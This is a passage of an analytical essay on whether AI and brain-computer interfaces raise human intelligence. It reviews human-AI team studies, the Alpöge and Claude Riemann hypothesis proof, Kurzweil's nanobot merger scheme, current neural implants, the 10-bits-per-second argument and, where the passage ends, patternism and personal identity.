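Garry Kasparov tried Vinge's chess experiment in 1998, in a match in León, Spain, where he and Veselin Topalov could both consult computers. The match ended 3–3, though Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess without computers a month earlier. Kasparov explained that he had lost his advantage in calculating tactics because both players had a machine to do it. If the computers had multiplied the players' abilities, he should have kept his lead.

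Human skill could still matter, though sometimes it was skill at something other than chess. In 2005 two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online chess tournament open to any combination of people and programs. They finished ahead of grandmasters who also used computers. The amateurs were good at consulting several programs and deciding which one to believe. Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a good process could beat a strong player with a poor one.

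The advantage then shrank. In a large online event in 2014, teams won 53 games and unaided programs won 42. By 2017 a program without human help had won a comparable tournament. Players in correspondence chess, who may use computers and have days for each move, now draw nearly all their games at the top level. These draws don't quite prove that people add nothing, since two perfect players would presumably also draw. But people have less to contribute as programs approach perfect play, because nobody can improve on it. Humans and computers were strongest together for fifteen or twenty years, which is close to Licklider's guess.

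### Teams in the laboratory

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments on other tasks, from spotting fake reviews to diagnosing disease. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, and each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. To combine the results, the researchers converted each difference in performance into standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores on a task normally vary.

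| The team compared with | Average difference |
|---|---|
| people alone | +0.64 |
| whichever was better alone | −0.23 |
| whichever was better, where that was the people | +0.46 |
| whichever was better, where that was the AI | −0.54 |

People usually did better with AI than without it, so their effective intelligence rose. But on average, the team did worse than the better of the two working alone. In one study of detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the team 69 percent. Teams did best where people alone outperformed the AI. In a bird-identification task, people scored 81 percent, the AI 73 percent and the team 90 percent. Results also looked better for creating content, such as text, than for making decisions, but only about a tenth of the measurements concerned creation.

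The pattern arises because a person improves on a machine's answers only if she corrects more errors than she causes. For example, if a machine gets 90 cases in 100 right, and she corrects five of its mistakes but spoils ten right answers, the team gets 85 right. Helping becomes harder as the machine improves, and when it gets 99 right, she can improve the result only by correcting the single mistake and leaving the other answers alone. People who are better at the task than the machine can correct more errors than they cause, which is why the birdwatchers gained.

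The experiments were done before most people had used a capable chatbot, and many used simple classifiers that answered yes or no. People can question a language model and ask for its reasons, so one might expect them to work better with it.

Medical trials have given that hope limited support. Ethan Goh and colleagues (2024) gave fifty American doctors difficult cases to diagnose. Those with GPT-4 scored 76 percent and those with the usual reference works 74 percent, a difference that chance could explain, while GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. In a 2025 follow-up on choosing treatments, GPT-4 raised doctors' scores by 6.5 points, which brought them about level with the model. Andrew Bean and colleagues (2025) ran a larger trial with 1,298 members of the public. Language models given a written description of a case named a relevant condition 95 percent of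 the time. People who described the same case to a model in their own words named one less than 35 percent of the time, no better than people without a model. Those using a model often left out symptoms or failed to pick the right suggestion from several.

Doctors have done better when the machine does a narrow task. In a Swedish trial with more than 105,000 women, radiologists who used AI to sort and mark mammograms found 29 percent more cancers and read 44 percent fewer images. The trial shows that AI helps radiologists, but it had no arm in which the AI worked alone, so it can't show how much the radiologists add to what the AI does.

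Forecasters also gain from AI. Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues gave 991 people a language model to consult about future events, and the participants' accuracy improved by about a quarter. A second version of the assistant, instructed to be overconfident and to ignore base rates, helped roughly as much. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from thinking the questions through in conversation rather than from the model's skill.

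It is hard to judge these gains from one's own experience. In early 2025, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, let sixteen experienced developers use AI on a random half of 246 tasks. They took 19 percent longer with AI but believed it had made them 20 percent faster. METR's follow-up in February 2026 suggested a real speed-up, but by then many developers were unwilling to do tasks without AI, which made the comparison unreliable. The tools have improved greatly since the first trial, so it is now useful mainly as evidence of how well developers judge their own speed. People who say that AI has multiplied their abilities may be right, but their own reports are weak evidence.

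### What happens to the person

This arithmetic holds the person's own ability fixed, but in practice it can fall. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without AI, the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one such growth fell from 28 percent before the clinics adopted it to 22 percent in the few months afterwards. The researchers did not assign patients at random, so a change in the patients or the workload could explain some of the drop.

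Randomised experiments have found a similar effect on learners. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students an ordinary chatbot, a chatbot that offered hints instead of answers, or no chatbot. Students with the ordinary chatbot did 48 percent better on practice problems than those with no chatbot, but 17 percent worse on an exam taken without AI. The chatbot that offered hints raised practice scores much more and did almost no harm to exam scores. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) had 52 software engineers learn an unfamiliar programming library. Those who used AI scored 50 percent on a test of the library, against 67 percent for those who wrote the code themselves.

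If a machine multiplies ability, someone whose own skill halves gets half as much from the machine. If it adds a very large amount instead, the loss barely affects the total as long as the machine is running. But the loss also makes the person less able to notice when the machine is wrong, and that ability was the main reason the better teams stayed ahead. The comparison of two kinds of chatbot in Turkey suggests that how much skill people lose depends largely on the tool's design. Engelbart included training in his system, but Kurzweil says little about it.

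### Alpöge, Claude and the Riemann hypothesis

The most impressive thing a person has done with an AI so far is probably the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on 20 November 2026. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns where the zeta function equals zero. It amounts to a claim about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. A suitably weighted count of the primes up to X is about X, and the hypothesis implies that the error is not much bigger than the square root of X. When X is a trillion, its square root is a million.

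Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude released the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. It is 17 million lines long, which Williams (2026) thinks is more than all the Lean that people have ever written (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). Two independently written checkers accepted it, and it depends only on Lean's three standard axioms (Rubinstein, 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). The proof is correct, but it is less obvious who found it.

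Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of an argument descended from one by Sergei Stepanov. Stepanov worked on a simpler relative of the Riemann hypothesis, in which one counts the solutions of an equation. One constructs a polynomial of degree D that is zero at every solution. Such a polynomial has at most D zeros, so the equation has at most D solutions. If the polynomial is zero m times over at each solution, this lowers the limit to D/m. Checking that a zero occurs m times requires taking derivatives, and the difficulty with the Riemann hypothesis itself is that nobody knows how to differentiate a whole number.

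Alpöge had been working with Claude on a toy problem that combined two different ideas. He writes that he steered these ideas to the right setting in the real problem, and that Claude then began to leave him "in awe". The plan was to use a chain of constructions called theta lifts instead of the repeated zeros, with each lift replacing one repetition. For a sum over the numbers up to X, Claude suggested using the square root of X lifts, which is a thousand when X is a million. Alpöge expected this one line to make mathematicians fall out of their chairs, and says there were tens of similar moments. His timeline runs from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a related result, to 16 November.

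This arrangement only partly matches the one Licklider described. Alpöge set the goal and chose the direction, but Claude supplied some of the decisive hypotheses, which Licklider had reserved for people, and Lean checked the result. Alpöge could not have checked it himself because, by his own account, he has little mastery of some of the advanced mathematics in the argument.

Observers disagree about what he added. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, argues that current AI could not have done it alone and that a brilliant mathematician "drove a deeply collaborative process". Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* likewise finds that this result, unlike other recent ones, seems to have required the expertise of its human guide. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, expects people to remember the proof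 as the moment they realised AI had overtaken humans in arguably the hardest kind of mental work. Both views could be true, because a machine may do most of the work better than any mathematician and still need one to guide it, much as the chess programs of 2005 needed their two amateurs.

An earlier attempt offers a partial comparison. In August, Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but had found a new result about prime numbers along the way and offered to write it up. Alpöge and a colleague, Ralph Furman, examined the work afterwards to understand it. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard told Scientific American that the problem had needed "a new real idea" and that the result seemed to provide one. So Claude could have a real idea without Alpöge's guidance, but it proved the Riemann hypothesis only with his help. This favours Marcus's view, but not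 decisively, because Alpöge and Claude could also build on OpenAI's October result, which was not available in August.

OpenAI's results suggest that human guidance may soon matter less. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports the proof of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, which keeps the zeros away from the edge of the region where they could lie but doesn't place them all on one line. Human experts have since worked through the proof, and one called its implications "staggering". The paper presenting the proof lists no human author. A spokesperson told the magazine that it came from "everyone at OpenAI", so it is unclear how much anyone there guided the work.

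If effective intelligence is what someone can accomplish with all available aids, Alpöge's has grown too much to express as a ratio. His understanding has not kept up. He announced the proof before he had mastered the mathematics around it, and Quanta Magazine found that his outline makes no sense to experts in the field. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard, who works on putting mathematics into Lean, as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that something which gives people no insight should not count as a proof. That goes too far, since people now know that the Riemann hypothesis is true and can rely on everything that follows from it. But they are right that knowing a result is different from understanding it, and so far AI has multiplied only people's ability to know results.

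The gap may be temporary. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) puts the original draft, written in ordinary mathematical language, at 60,000 pages. Marcus gives 250,000, a figure that Alpöge later admitted was a joke. Within five days of the announcement there was a Lean version of only 76,000 lines, which Rubinstein also checked. He is writing a guide for human readers with the help of three AI systems, but his second draft, at 265 pages, still rests on thirteen statements that it doesn't prove outright. The mathematician Terence Tao has argued that his profession should give less credit for being first to a proof and more for "proof digestion", his term for explaining a result and finding the right proof of it. AI can help with digestion as well, and if it does, mathematicians may end up understanding more than they could have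 alone.

Cutts (2026), in *AI is turning math into a science*, observes that mathematicians used to be "telescope and astronomer in one". Nobody objects when an astronomer uses a better telescope to see further, but Claude, unlike a telescope, also suggested where to look. The mathematician David Holmes told Quanta Magazine that authorship has always bundled several things together, including having the idea, writing the text, taking responsibility and being able to answer questions. Alpöge and Claude split these roles, with Alpöge taking responsibility, Claude writing most of the text, and both contributing ideas.

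Whether Claude multiplied Alpöge's intelligence or he used Claude's depends on what other people could have done in his place. One could test this by giving the same model and computing budget to a leading number theorist and to a competent graduate student, and by running the model alone. If the number theorist got much further than the student, and the student much further than the model alone, "multiplied" would be a fair description. If all three reached the same proof, Alpöge's main contribution would have been deciding to seek it.

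## Merging: how a brain could be joined to a computer

Alpöge worked with Claude by typing and reading. Kurzweil wants to eliminate the keyboard and screen, which he thinks slow people's access to AI. "Ultimately, we want to merge [the smartphone] with the brain," he said in September 2026, as Oreskovic reported. A phone in the brain would only speed up the connection, and the machine's processing would remain separate from the person's thinking. Kurzweil's full plan is for the computer to work as an additional part of the brain.

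### Nanobots and the cloud neocortex

Kurzweil has described the mechanism many times since 2003, and it has four steps:

1. Billions of nanobots enter the bloodstream and travel through the brain's capillaries, so nobody has to open the skull.
2. Each nanobot stays close to some neurons, detects when they fire, and can make them fire or stop them from firing.
3. The nanobots communicate wirelessly with one another and with computers outside the body.
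4. The computers run simulated neurons, which exchange signals with the top of the neocortex and act as further layers of it.

In The Futurist, Kurzweil emphasised new connections inside the brain. Nanobots could connect two distant neurons if one beside the first neuron signalled when that neuron fired, and one beside the second then made the second neuron fire. Nanobots could also break a connection by suppressing a neuron's firing. Later he gave more prominence to connecting the brain to the cloud. In a 2014 TED talk, which Subsense quotes, he spoke of connecting "our neocortex to a synthetic neocortex in the cloud". In his summary of the 2024 book, he expects this link in the late 2030s and compares it to a phone that gets most of its computing power from remote servers.

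Kurzweil cites human evolution as a precedent. Our ancestors' brains grew, most noticeably behind the forehead, and he argues that the extra neocortex made language, art and science possible. The skull limits how large a brain can grow, but a data centre has no such limit, so he expects a second expansion of the neocortex to bring abilities as hard for us to imagine as music would be for a mouse.

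### Three hundred million pattern recognisers

The scheme relies on a theory of the neocortex that Kurzweil set out in *How to Create a Mind* (2012). He argues that the neocortex is one small circuit repeated about 300 million times. Each copy has about a hundred neurons and learns to recognise one pattern. The copies form a hierarchy, in which low ones recognise strokes, higher ones letters, and still higher ones words. Signals also travel down the hierarchy. When the recogniser for "apple" has received A, P, P and L, it sends a signal that makes the recogniser for E more likely to fire, which is why people can read a word with a smudged last letter. The recognisers at the top, by his account, respond to things like irony and beauty.

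If the neocortex is built from one repeated circuit, merging becomes much easier. Engineers would have to understand only that circuit, and they could add copies of it at the top of the neocortex's hierarchy, where the existing brain would use them as it uses its own. If each region instead has its own design, they would have to work out what kind of region to add and how to connect it to the others.

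By "top layer", Kurzweil means the highest levels of his hierarchy, which would be spread over many regions of the neocortex, so the nanobots would have to find them. These levels are different from the six layers of cells that anatomists distinguish in the neocortex, which is a sheet a few millimetres thick. The most abstract thinking doesn't happen in the outermost of those six layers.

There is good evidence that the neocortex is flexible. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, review experiments in which blind people learned to see through a camera that projected its image onto the skin of their backs. In people born blind, the region that normally handles vision helps to process sentences, so its design probably isn't specific to either task.

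But flexibility doesn't prove that the circuits are identical. The idea of a repeating unit comes from Vernon Mountcastle, who discovered in the 1950s that neurons stacked in a column of cortex tend to respond to the same thing. In 2005, Jonathan Horton and Daniel Adams reviewed fifty years of research and concluded that nobody had found what the columns were for. Some squirrel monkeys have clear columns for the left and right eye and others have almost none, yet all of them seem to see equally well. Nobody has identified Kurzweil's hundred-neuron recogniser under a microscope.

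The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained in the New Yorker in 2012 that the theory was neither new nor well tested, and that existing machines built as hierarchies of pattern recognisers didn't work very well. The last point no longer holds, because deep neural networks are hierarchies of this kind and they now recognise images and write proofs. Their success shows that a hierarchy is a good way to build a machine, but not that the brain is built that way. The philosopher Colin McGinn objected that recognising patterns is only part of what a mind does, since people also imagine, want and decide. The brain uses structures outside the neocortex for some of this. The basal ganglia, for example, help to select actions, and four-fifths of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum. A person with a vastly larger neocortex and the same basal ganglia might have many more ideas without getting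 any better at choosing between them.

### What the nanobots would need

The brain contains about 600 kilometres of capillaries, and almost every neuron is within about 20 micrometres of one. This makes Kurzweil's route attractive, because an electrode in brain tissue can pick out a single neuron's firing from 50 micrometres or more. But a red blood cell barely fits through a capillary, so a nanobot of the same size would block any capillary it parked in. Even one billion parked nanobots, the low end of Kurzweil's "billions", would mean one every 600 micrometres. Capillaries branch every 60 micrometres or so, so about one stretch in ten would be blocked. In mice with a form of Alzheimer's disease, white blood cells block only about 2 percent of the brain's capillaries, and clearing them improves blood flow and memory. Nanobots that kept moving would not block anything, but they would pass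 each neuron in a fraction of a second. To stay near a neuron without blocking blood flow, they would have to be much smaller than Kurzweil says or leave the blood.

**A way across the blood-brain barrier.** The cells that line the brain's capillaries fit together so tightly that most large molecules can't get between them. Kurzweil pointed out in 2006 that nanoparticles can carry drugs through this barrier. But those particles are typically about 100 nanometres across, and a nanobot the size of a red blood cell would have more than 100,000 times their volume. White blood cells squeeze through vessel walls during infections, so a large object can cross, but a billion crossings might do a lot of damage.

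**Power.** A nanobot with the volume of a red blood cell would have about 1.4 picowatts (trillionths of a watt) if it used as much power per unit of volume as brain tissue. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that a typical neuron in the cortex transmits about 10 bits a second. At that rate, the nanobot could use about 0.14 picojoules per bit. A Bluetooth radio uses roughly 70,000 times as much. The nanobot would probably need to burn sugar faster than brain tissue does, receive power beamed from outside the head, and send its signal only as far as a nearby relay.

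Cooling is the easier part. The brain produces 20 watts of heat, and the blood that carries it away warms by less than half a degree. If nanobots spread evenly through the brain produced another 20 watts, the brain would warm by about another half a degree. Local hot spots are the danger, so engineers worry more about heat from a single large implant.

Reading a neuron means detecting electrical pulses that last about a thousandth of a second. Writing to a neuron means making it fire, which is harder because a pulse of current strong enough to do this usually makes its neighbours fire too. Stimulating the retina can now restore some sight, although Zheng and Meister earlier described such attempts as altogether unsuccessful. In a 2025 trial of a 378-pixel chip, 26 of the 32 people who completed a year could read letters on an eye chart clearly better than before. But they saw in black and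 white and much less sharply than normal, and the chip relied on retinal cells that were still working.

Computers can exchange files because engineers agreed on formats, but brains have no common format because each person's neurons form their own connections through experience. The cloud neocortex would therefore have to learn what each neuron's firing means in a particular brain, and that brain would have to learn to use the signals it received back.

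Experiments on monkeys suggest that brains can adapt to a connection with a computer, within limits. Patrick Sadtler and colleagues (2014) connected neurons in the motor cortex to a cursor, then changed the rule that turned firing into movement. The monkeys adapted within hours if the new rule used combinations of firing that their brains already produced. If it required new combinations, they mostly failed that day, and in later experiments they needed a week or more of training. A cloud neocortex with millions of connections would require a great many new combinations.

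The lack of a shared code is also the main obstacle to what Kurzweil called downloading "new knowledge and skills". Only a small amount of data would be involved. Zheng and Meister calculate that someone who took in 10 bits a second, day and night for a hundred years, would acquire less than 4 gigabytes, which an ordinary home internet connection could deliver in about five minutes. But the brain would have to store it by adjusting the right connections among a hundred trillion, and nobody knows which ones they are. For physical skills, the right connections also depend on the body. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, gives the example of a pianist, whose brain has adapted to the size and strength of her own hands. Copying her brain activity into someone with different hands would not make him a pianist, although well-aimed stimulation might help him learn faster.

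### Devices in late 2026

Existing brain-computer interfaces meet few of these requirements. They mostly read from the motor cortex, which controls movement, because their makers designed them mainly to let people with paralysis use a computer.

| Company | How it reaches the brain | Electrodes | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuralink | flexible threads in the cortex | 1,024 | more than 30 |
| Paradromics | fine wires in the cortex | 421 | first patients in 2026 |
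| Synchron | a stent in a large vein | 16 | 10 in its first two trials |
| Merge Labs | molecules and ultrasound | none | at the research stage |
| Subsense | nanoparticles through the nose | none | none, tests on mice |

Neuralink has the most patients. According to Silverman's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, the company received permission in November 2026 for the first American pivotal trial of an implanted interface, which regulators use to decide whether a device can go on sale. The implant is still experimental. Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* lists active studies of device control and speech, and an upcoming one on vision, for which the company has already put an implant in a blind cat.

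Its first patient was Noland Arbaugh, whom a swimming accident had paralysed from the neck down. In January 2024 a surgeon removed a disc of his skull, and a robot sewed the threads into his motor cortex. The implant lets Arbaugh move a cursor by thinking about moving it, so he reaches AI through the same chat windows as everybody else. Vance writes in *The Merge* that Arbaugh would have AI "fused right into his brain" while other people reach it through chat windows, which overstates what the implant does.

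Arbaugh performs well on Webgrid, a test in which a player clicks on squares as they light up in a grid. With about a thousand squares, each correct click is worth about 10 bits. Arbaugh reached 8 bits a second in 2024, or about 48 squares a minute, while Neuralink's engineers scored about 10 bits a second with a mouse. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* used a different pointing test and measured 4.8 to 6.4 bits a second for a mouse and less than half a bit a second for an interface that needs no surgery. The two tests calculate bits differently, so scores can be reliably compared only within each test.

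By the time Arbaugh set his record, about 85 percent of his threads had slipped out of position, and Neuralink had rewritten the software to get more from the electrodes that still worked. He therefore used only a small part of the device to nearly match the performance of a computer mouse, which suggests that the number of electrodes did not limit him.

Implants for speech have advanced even more. Casey Harrell, who has the paralysing disease ALS, received 256 electrodes in a trial at the University of California, Davis. He used the system at home for almost two years, averaging 56 words a minute, about a third of conversational speed. When researchers gave him sentences to say, the system got more than 99 percent of the words right. *Brain Implant Lets Man With Severe Paralysis Speak in His Own Voice* (Cassella, 2026) reports that he can now speak on his own terms. In September 2026 Paradromics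 announced that its first participant, a Michigan woman with motor neuron disease, had gone from copying the researchers' sentences to talking to her grandchildren on the phone in her own words.

Implants for a merger would also have to last for decades. Paradromics has reported stable recordings over four years, but in two sheep.

Synchron's device is the closest to Kurzweil's idea of going through the blood vessels. A surgeon threads it up from the neck into a vein over the motor cortex, so the skull stays closed. However, that vein is many hundreds of times wider than a capillary, and electrodes inside it pick up only the combined activity of many neurons. The first two users typed 14 and 20 characters a minute, using an eye tracker to point and the implant to click. Merge Labs, which Sam Altman co-founded, hopes to avoid this trade-off between safety and detail. When it announced about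 $250 million in funding in January 2026, it said it would connect to neurons with molecules and send the signals by ultrasound, but it had no device ready for patients.

Neuralink's implant has more electrodes than its rivals' do, but the neocortex has about 16 billion neurons. Even if every electrode recorded a different neuron, the implant would reach fewer than one in ten million. Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording found in 2011 that the number of neurons scientists could record at once had doubled about every seven years since the 1950s. At that pace, going from a thousand neurons to a billion, which takes twenty doublings, would take 140 years. Reaching a billion in the late 2030s would require the number to double about every seven months, more than twice as fast as computing has been getting cheaper.

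The pace may pick up. Microscopes have recorded up to a million neurons at once in mice, but this requires a window in the skull and neurons genetically altered to glow when active. Recording is also only half of the link. The seven-year figure is still a reason not to assume that the law of accelerating returns applies to the whole scheme. The computing power for the cloud neocortex may well be available decades before the connection to it.

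Each added thread pushes brain tissue aside. A patent that Neuralink received in November 2026 describes a way to avoid this. Technicians would grow neurons outside the body and lay them on the surface of the cortex, and the neurons would then grow into the brain. A camera or electrodes would read their activity, and light would make them fire (Inside BCI, *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface*, 2026). Living neurons already have a power supply and form connections without guidance, so they meet two of the hardest requirements better than nanobots do, though a patent doesn't show that the method works in people.

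### Subsense

Kurzweil chose to advise a company that uses nanoparticles. Neurotech Reports' *Subsense Looks to Nanoparticles as Unique BCI Approach* (2025) explains the two kinds of particle involved, both of which enter through the nose or a vein:

- For writing, a particle less than 100 nanometres across has a core that changes shape in a magnetic field. The core squeezes a shell that turns pressure into electricity, and the resulting electric field stimulates nearby neurons.
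- For reading, another particle scatters light differently depending on the electric field around it. A helmet shines near-infrared light into the head and measures what comes back.

The particles have no computer, motor or battery. A cap outside the head supplies the energy and does all the processing, which avoids almost all of the power problem. But working from outside the head makes individual neurons much harder to reach. Light scatters so much in the skull that caps of this type normally locate brain activity only to within a centimetre or more, and a square centimetre of cortex contains several million neurons. A magnetic field from outside also covers many neurons at once. Subsense has not shown a way to tell the particles apart, which it would need.

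The company has raised $27 million and is still experimenting on mice. The cap that Oreskovic saw in September was a non-working mock-up. The company's first goal is to treat conditions such as Parkinson's disease and epilepsy. Stimulating a whole brain region can be enough for that, so the company could succeed without getting any closer to a cloud neocortex.

"We can actually speed up the brain itself; that's the ultimate goal," Kurzweil said in November, according to *Robot cage fights and snorting nanoparticles* (Oreskovic, 2026). Stimulation can make a neuron fire at a chosen moment, but it can't make neurons work as fast as transistors. In his own scheme, thinking speeds up because it moves from neurons to computers.

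### Ten bits a second

Elon Musk gives a simpler reason for connecting brains to computers. He founded Neuralink because he thinks slow input and output hold people back, especially output through their fingers. "We have a bandwidth problem," he said in 2018. If he is right, even an interface that added no brain capacity would make people much more capable.

Zheng and Meister, two biologists at Caltech, call this the "Musk illusion". They argue that the mind is the slow part, and that fingers keep up with it quite well. Their evidence is measurements of how much information people's behaviour contains. A good typist types 120 words a minute, or 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second. Over a sixteen-hour day that would come to 72 kilobytes, or about 115,000 words of compressed text.

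Typing might be slow because of the hands, so they looked for tasks that separate perceiving from moving. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it. The cube has about 2<sup>65</sup> arrangements, and one record holder memorised his in 5.5 seconds:

65 bits / 5.5 seconds ≈ 12 bits per second

Memorising is slow even though it doesn't involve the hands. The winner of a contest in memorising packs of cards managed about 18 bits a second, and a champion at memorising binary digits managed 5.

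The light-sensitive cones of one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits a second, but people use only roughly one bit in every hundred million. Zheng and Meister say they can't explain why. They predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits a second however many electrodes were used, and that a telephone would work just as well.

"About ten" is a loose figure. Their own table runs from 5 bits a second for some tasks to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects. It puts speech at 39 and listening at 13. *What Needs to be Known* (2025) helps to explain this apparent contradiction, since it finds that speech carries about 39 bits a second if one counts sounds, but only about 13 if one counts words. A listener who knows the language can predict most of the sounds in a word, so each sound gives her less information. Musk's argument still fails, because even 50 bits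 a second is tiny by the standards of electronics.

Most people type more slowly than an expert typist. Someone who types 36 words a minute on a phone produces 3 bits a second, so a perfect interface could make her three or four times as fast. But she could get the same improvement by dictating to the phone.

Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski published a reply that accepts the limit of 10 bits a second for deliberate thought but rejects it for the nervous system as a whole. Standing, walking and recovering from a stumble all require a constant stream of unconscious corrections. Counting these would give "a vastly higher bit rate", Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024). The objection is fair, but it doesn't help Musk much, since he wants to exchange thoughts with an AI, and Sauerbrei called the argument about conscious tasks "pretty airtight".

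In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Matt Angle agrees that people decide slowly but says a simple interface still isn't enough. Angle runs Paradromics and so has a commercial interest in fast interfaces. A number plate contains only a few characters, but a speed camera needs a sharp picture to read it. Similarly, an implant may have to record a huge amount of brain activity to find the few bits a person intends. This is right, and it justifies more electrodes for patients like Harrell. But it also means that the extra electrodes mainly reduce errors. Once an implant can read everything a person intends to say, adding more won't help them say it faster.

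Angle also calculates that describing a body's posture takes about 465 bits a second, assuming 14 groups of joints with 10 positions each, measured 10 times a second. That figure would apply only if all the joints moved independently, and they don't. He argues more convincingly that many paralysed people would rather feel that they were moving a robot arm themselves, even if they could control it with a few spoken words. An interface could be well worth having for that reason without making anybody more intelligent.

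Jiang adds that reading the brain faster would raise a problem of consent. While someone talks, her brain also prepares words that she decides not to say. An implant that sent them all would be fast, but they would not be her statements. She has to choose which ones to send, and choosing is the slow part. Jiang expects large gains at first, as implants bypass damaged nerves, and then much smaller ones. He also notes that all the measurements come from people acting through their bodies, so nobody has ruled out a faster stream of thoughts inside. The evidence from speedcubers makes such a stream less likely.

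### Bostrom's objection

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom applied similar reasoning to information going into the brain. Implants carry risks such as infection and bleeding, which a paralysed patient may accept but a healthy person has little reason to, since they can already get information from a screen. The eye sends the brain about ten million bits a second, which a large, specialised visual cortex interprets. Reading uses only 28 to 45 bits a second. A cable into the brain would therefore add capacity where there is already capacity to spare.

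Bostrom concluded that more data would not help without upgrades to the parts of the brain that interpret it. Those parts make up most of the brain, so upgrading them would require a "whole-brain prosthesis". He regarded this as another name for artificial general intelligence, and anyone who could build that would not need the brain.

This is a strong objection to Musk's argument, but the 10-bit limit does not refute the merger thesis. Kurzweil's cloud neocortex is meant to be the missing upgrade. It would add capacity for thinking, and the rate at which someone produces bits is a poor measure of thinking. A chess grandmaster with 35 legal moves and three minutes to choose one produces about 0.03 bits a second, several hundred times less than a typist. If extra cortex let her examine a thousand times as many continuations, she would play much better while still producing 0.03 bits a second.

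However, Bostrom's objection can be adapted to this case. A chess program on a laptop already examines those continuations and can show her the move on the screen. The move contains about 5 bits, so she gains nothing by receiving it through an implant. An implant is useful only if she is supposed to take part in the thinking, which means sharing all the intermediate work that never appears on the screen. That requires much more bandwidth than sending any message does.

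The brain contains a connection of this kind, the corpus callosum, a bundle of about 200 million nerve fibres that joins the left and right halves. If each fibre carried 10 bits a second, as Zheng and Meister estimate for a cortical neuron, the bundle would carry 2 billion bits a second, while the person as a whole would still produce about 10. Surgeons have sometimes cut the corpus callosum to treat severe epilepsy. Afterwards, each half of the brain can have information that the other lacks. If researchers show a picture only to the right half, the patient often says that he saw nothing, because the left half usually controls speech, but his left hand, which the right half controls, can pick out the matching object.

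A cloud neocortex connected by a narrow link might be as isolated as the silent half of a split brain, even though it would be much more intelligent. To match the corpus callosum, Neuralink would need about 200,000 times as many electrodes as it has now, and they would have to write as well as read. Fewer might be enough. People born without a corpus callosum usually have much milder symptoms than people who lose it to surgery, so a growing brain can manage with other, thinner connections. Distance is less of a problem, because signals already take 10 milliseconds or more to cross between the halves, and a nearby data centre can respond in about that time.

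A wide connection might still leave the person thinking about one thing at a time. Meister told Scientific American that the reason for this restriction is "a deep mystery". In the same article, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador suggested that no amount of neural engineering may be able to get around it. Zheng and Meister discuss one possible explanation, that brains evolved to steer a body, which can only go one way at once. If the restriction instead comes from a shortage of cortex, more cortex could relieve it, and a merged person might follow a thousand lines of thought at once. If it comes from the way the whole brain is organised, most of the thinking in the cloud would happen without her, and she would learn the results at about the speed of reading.

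## Whether the merged person is the same person

According to the merger thesis, we will become more intelligent ourselves, so the person who begins the merger must survive it. If she dies in the process and a highly intelligent successor takes her place, the forecast has failed for her.

"The same person" can mean someone whose character hasn't changed, or someone who still exists, whatever their character. When people say a soldier came home a different person, they mean that his character changed. He is still his mother's son and still owns his house. The thesis can allow for merging to change a person's character greatly, but the person must continue to exist.

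### Patternism

Under Kurzweil's patternism, a person's survival depends on a pattern of information. *Artificial You*, a review in The Philosophers' Magazine of a book by Susan Schneider, describes this pattern as the connections between neurons that underlie the person's memories, personality and attitudes.

In 2005, Kurzweil argued that he is a lasting pattern rather than the matter in his body, which is constantly replaced. By his figures, the protein filaments that give a neuron its structure have a half-life of about ten minutes, the proteins that power its synapses last about an hour, and some of its receptors last five days. He concluded that a neuron replaces all its molecules within a month. He compared himself to the shape that water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream. The shape can last for years, although the water is always new.

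He exaggerated the turnover. Neurons in the cortex keep their DNA for life. Researchers discovered this by measuring carbon-14, which nuclear tests had added to the air. The level in the DNA of a person's cortical neurons matches the level in the air at about the time the person was born. This hardly matters to the argument, because few people think their identity depends on their DNA molecules.

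More seriously, turnover rules out only the view that a person needs exactly the same matter to survive, and Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, suspects nobody holds that view. The main rival to patternism is the view that a person is a living organism, and organisms stay alive by replacing their matter, so turnover fits both views equally well. The two views differ only when the new parts aren't alive, which is the case that matters for a merger.

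### A transfer and a copy

Hans Moravec defended much the same view under the name "pattern-identity" in his 1988 book *Mind Children*, and illustrated it with an imagined operation. While the patient is awake, a robot surgeon measures a thin layer of the brain's surface and writes a program that imitates it. The patient presses a button to switch between the layer and the program until he is satisfied that he can't tell the difference. The surgeon then removes the layer and starts on the next. At the end the skull is empty, the old body dies, and the patient wakes up in a new one.

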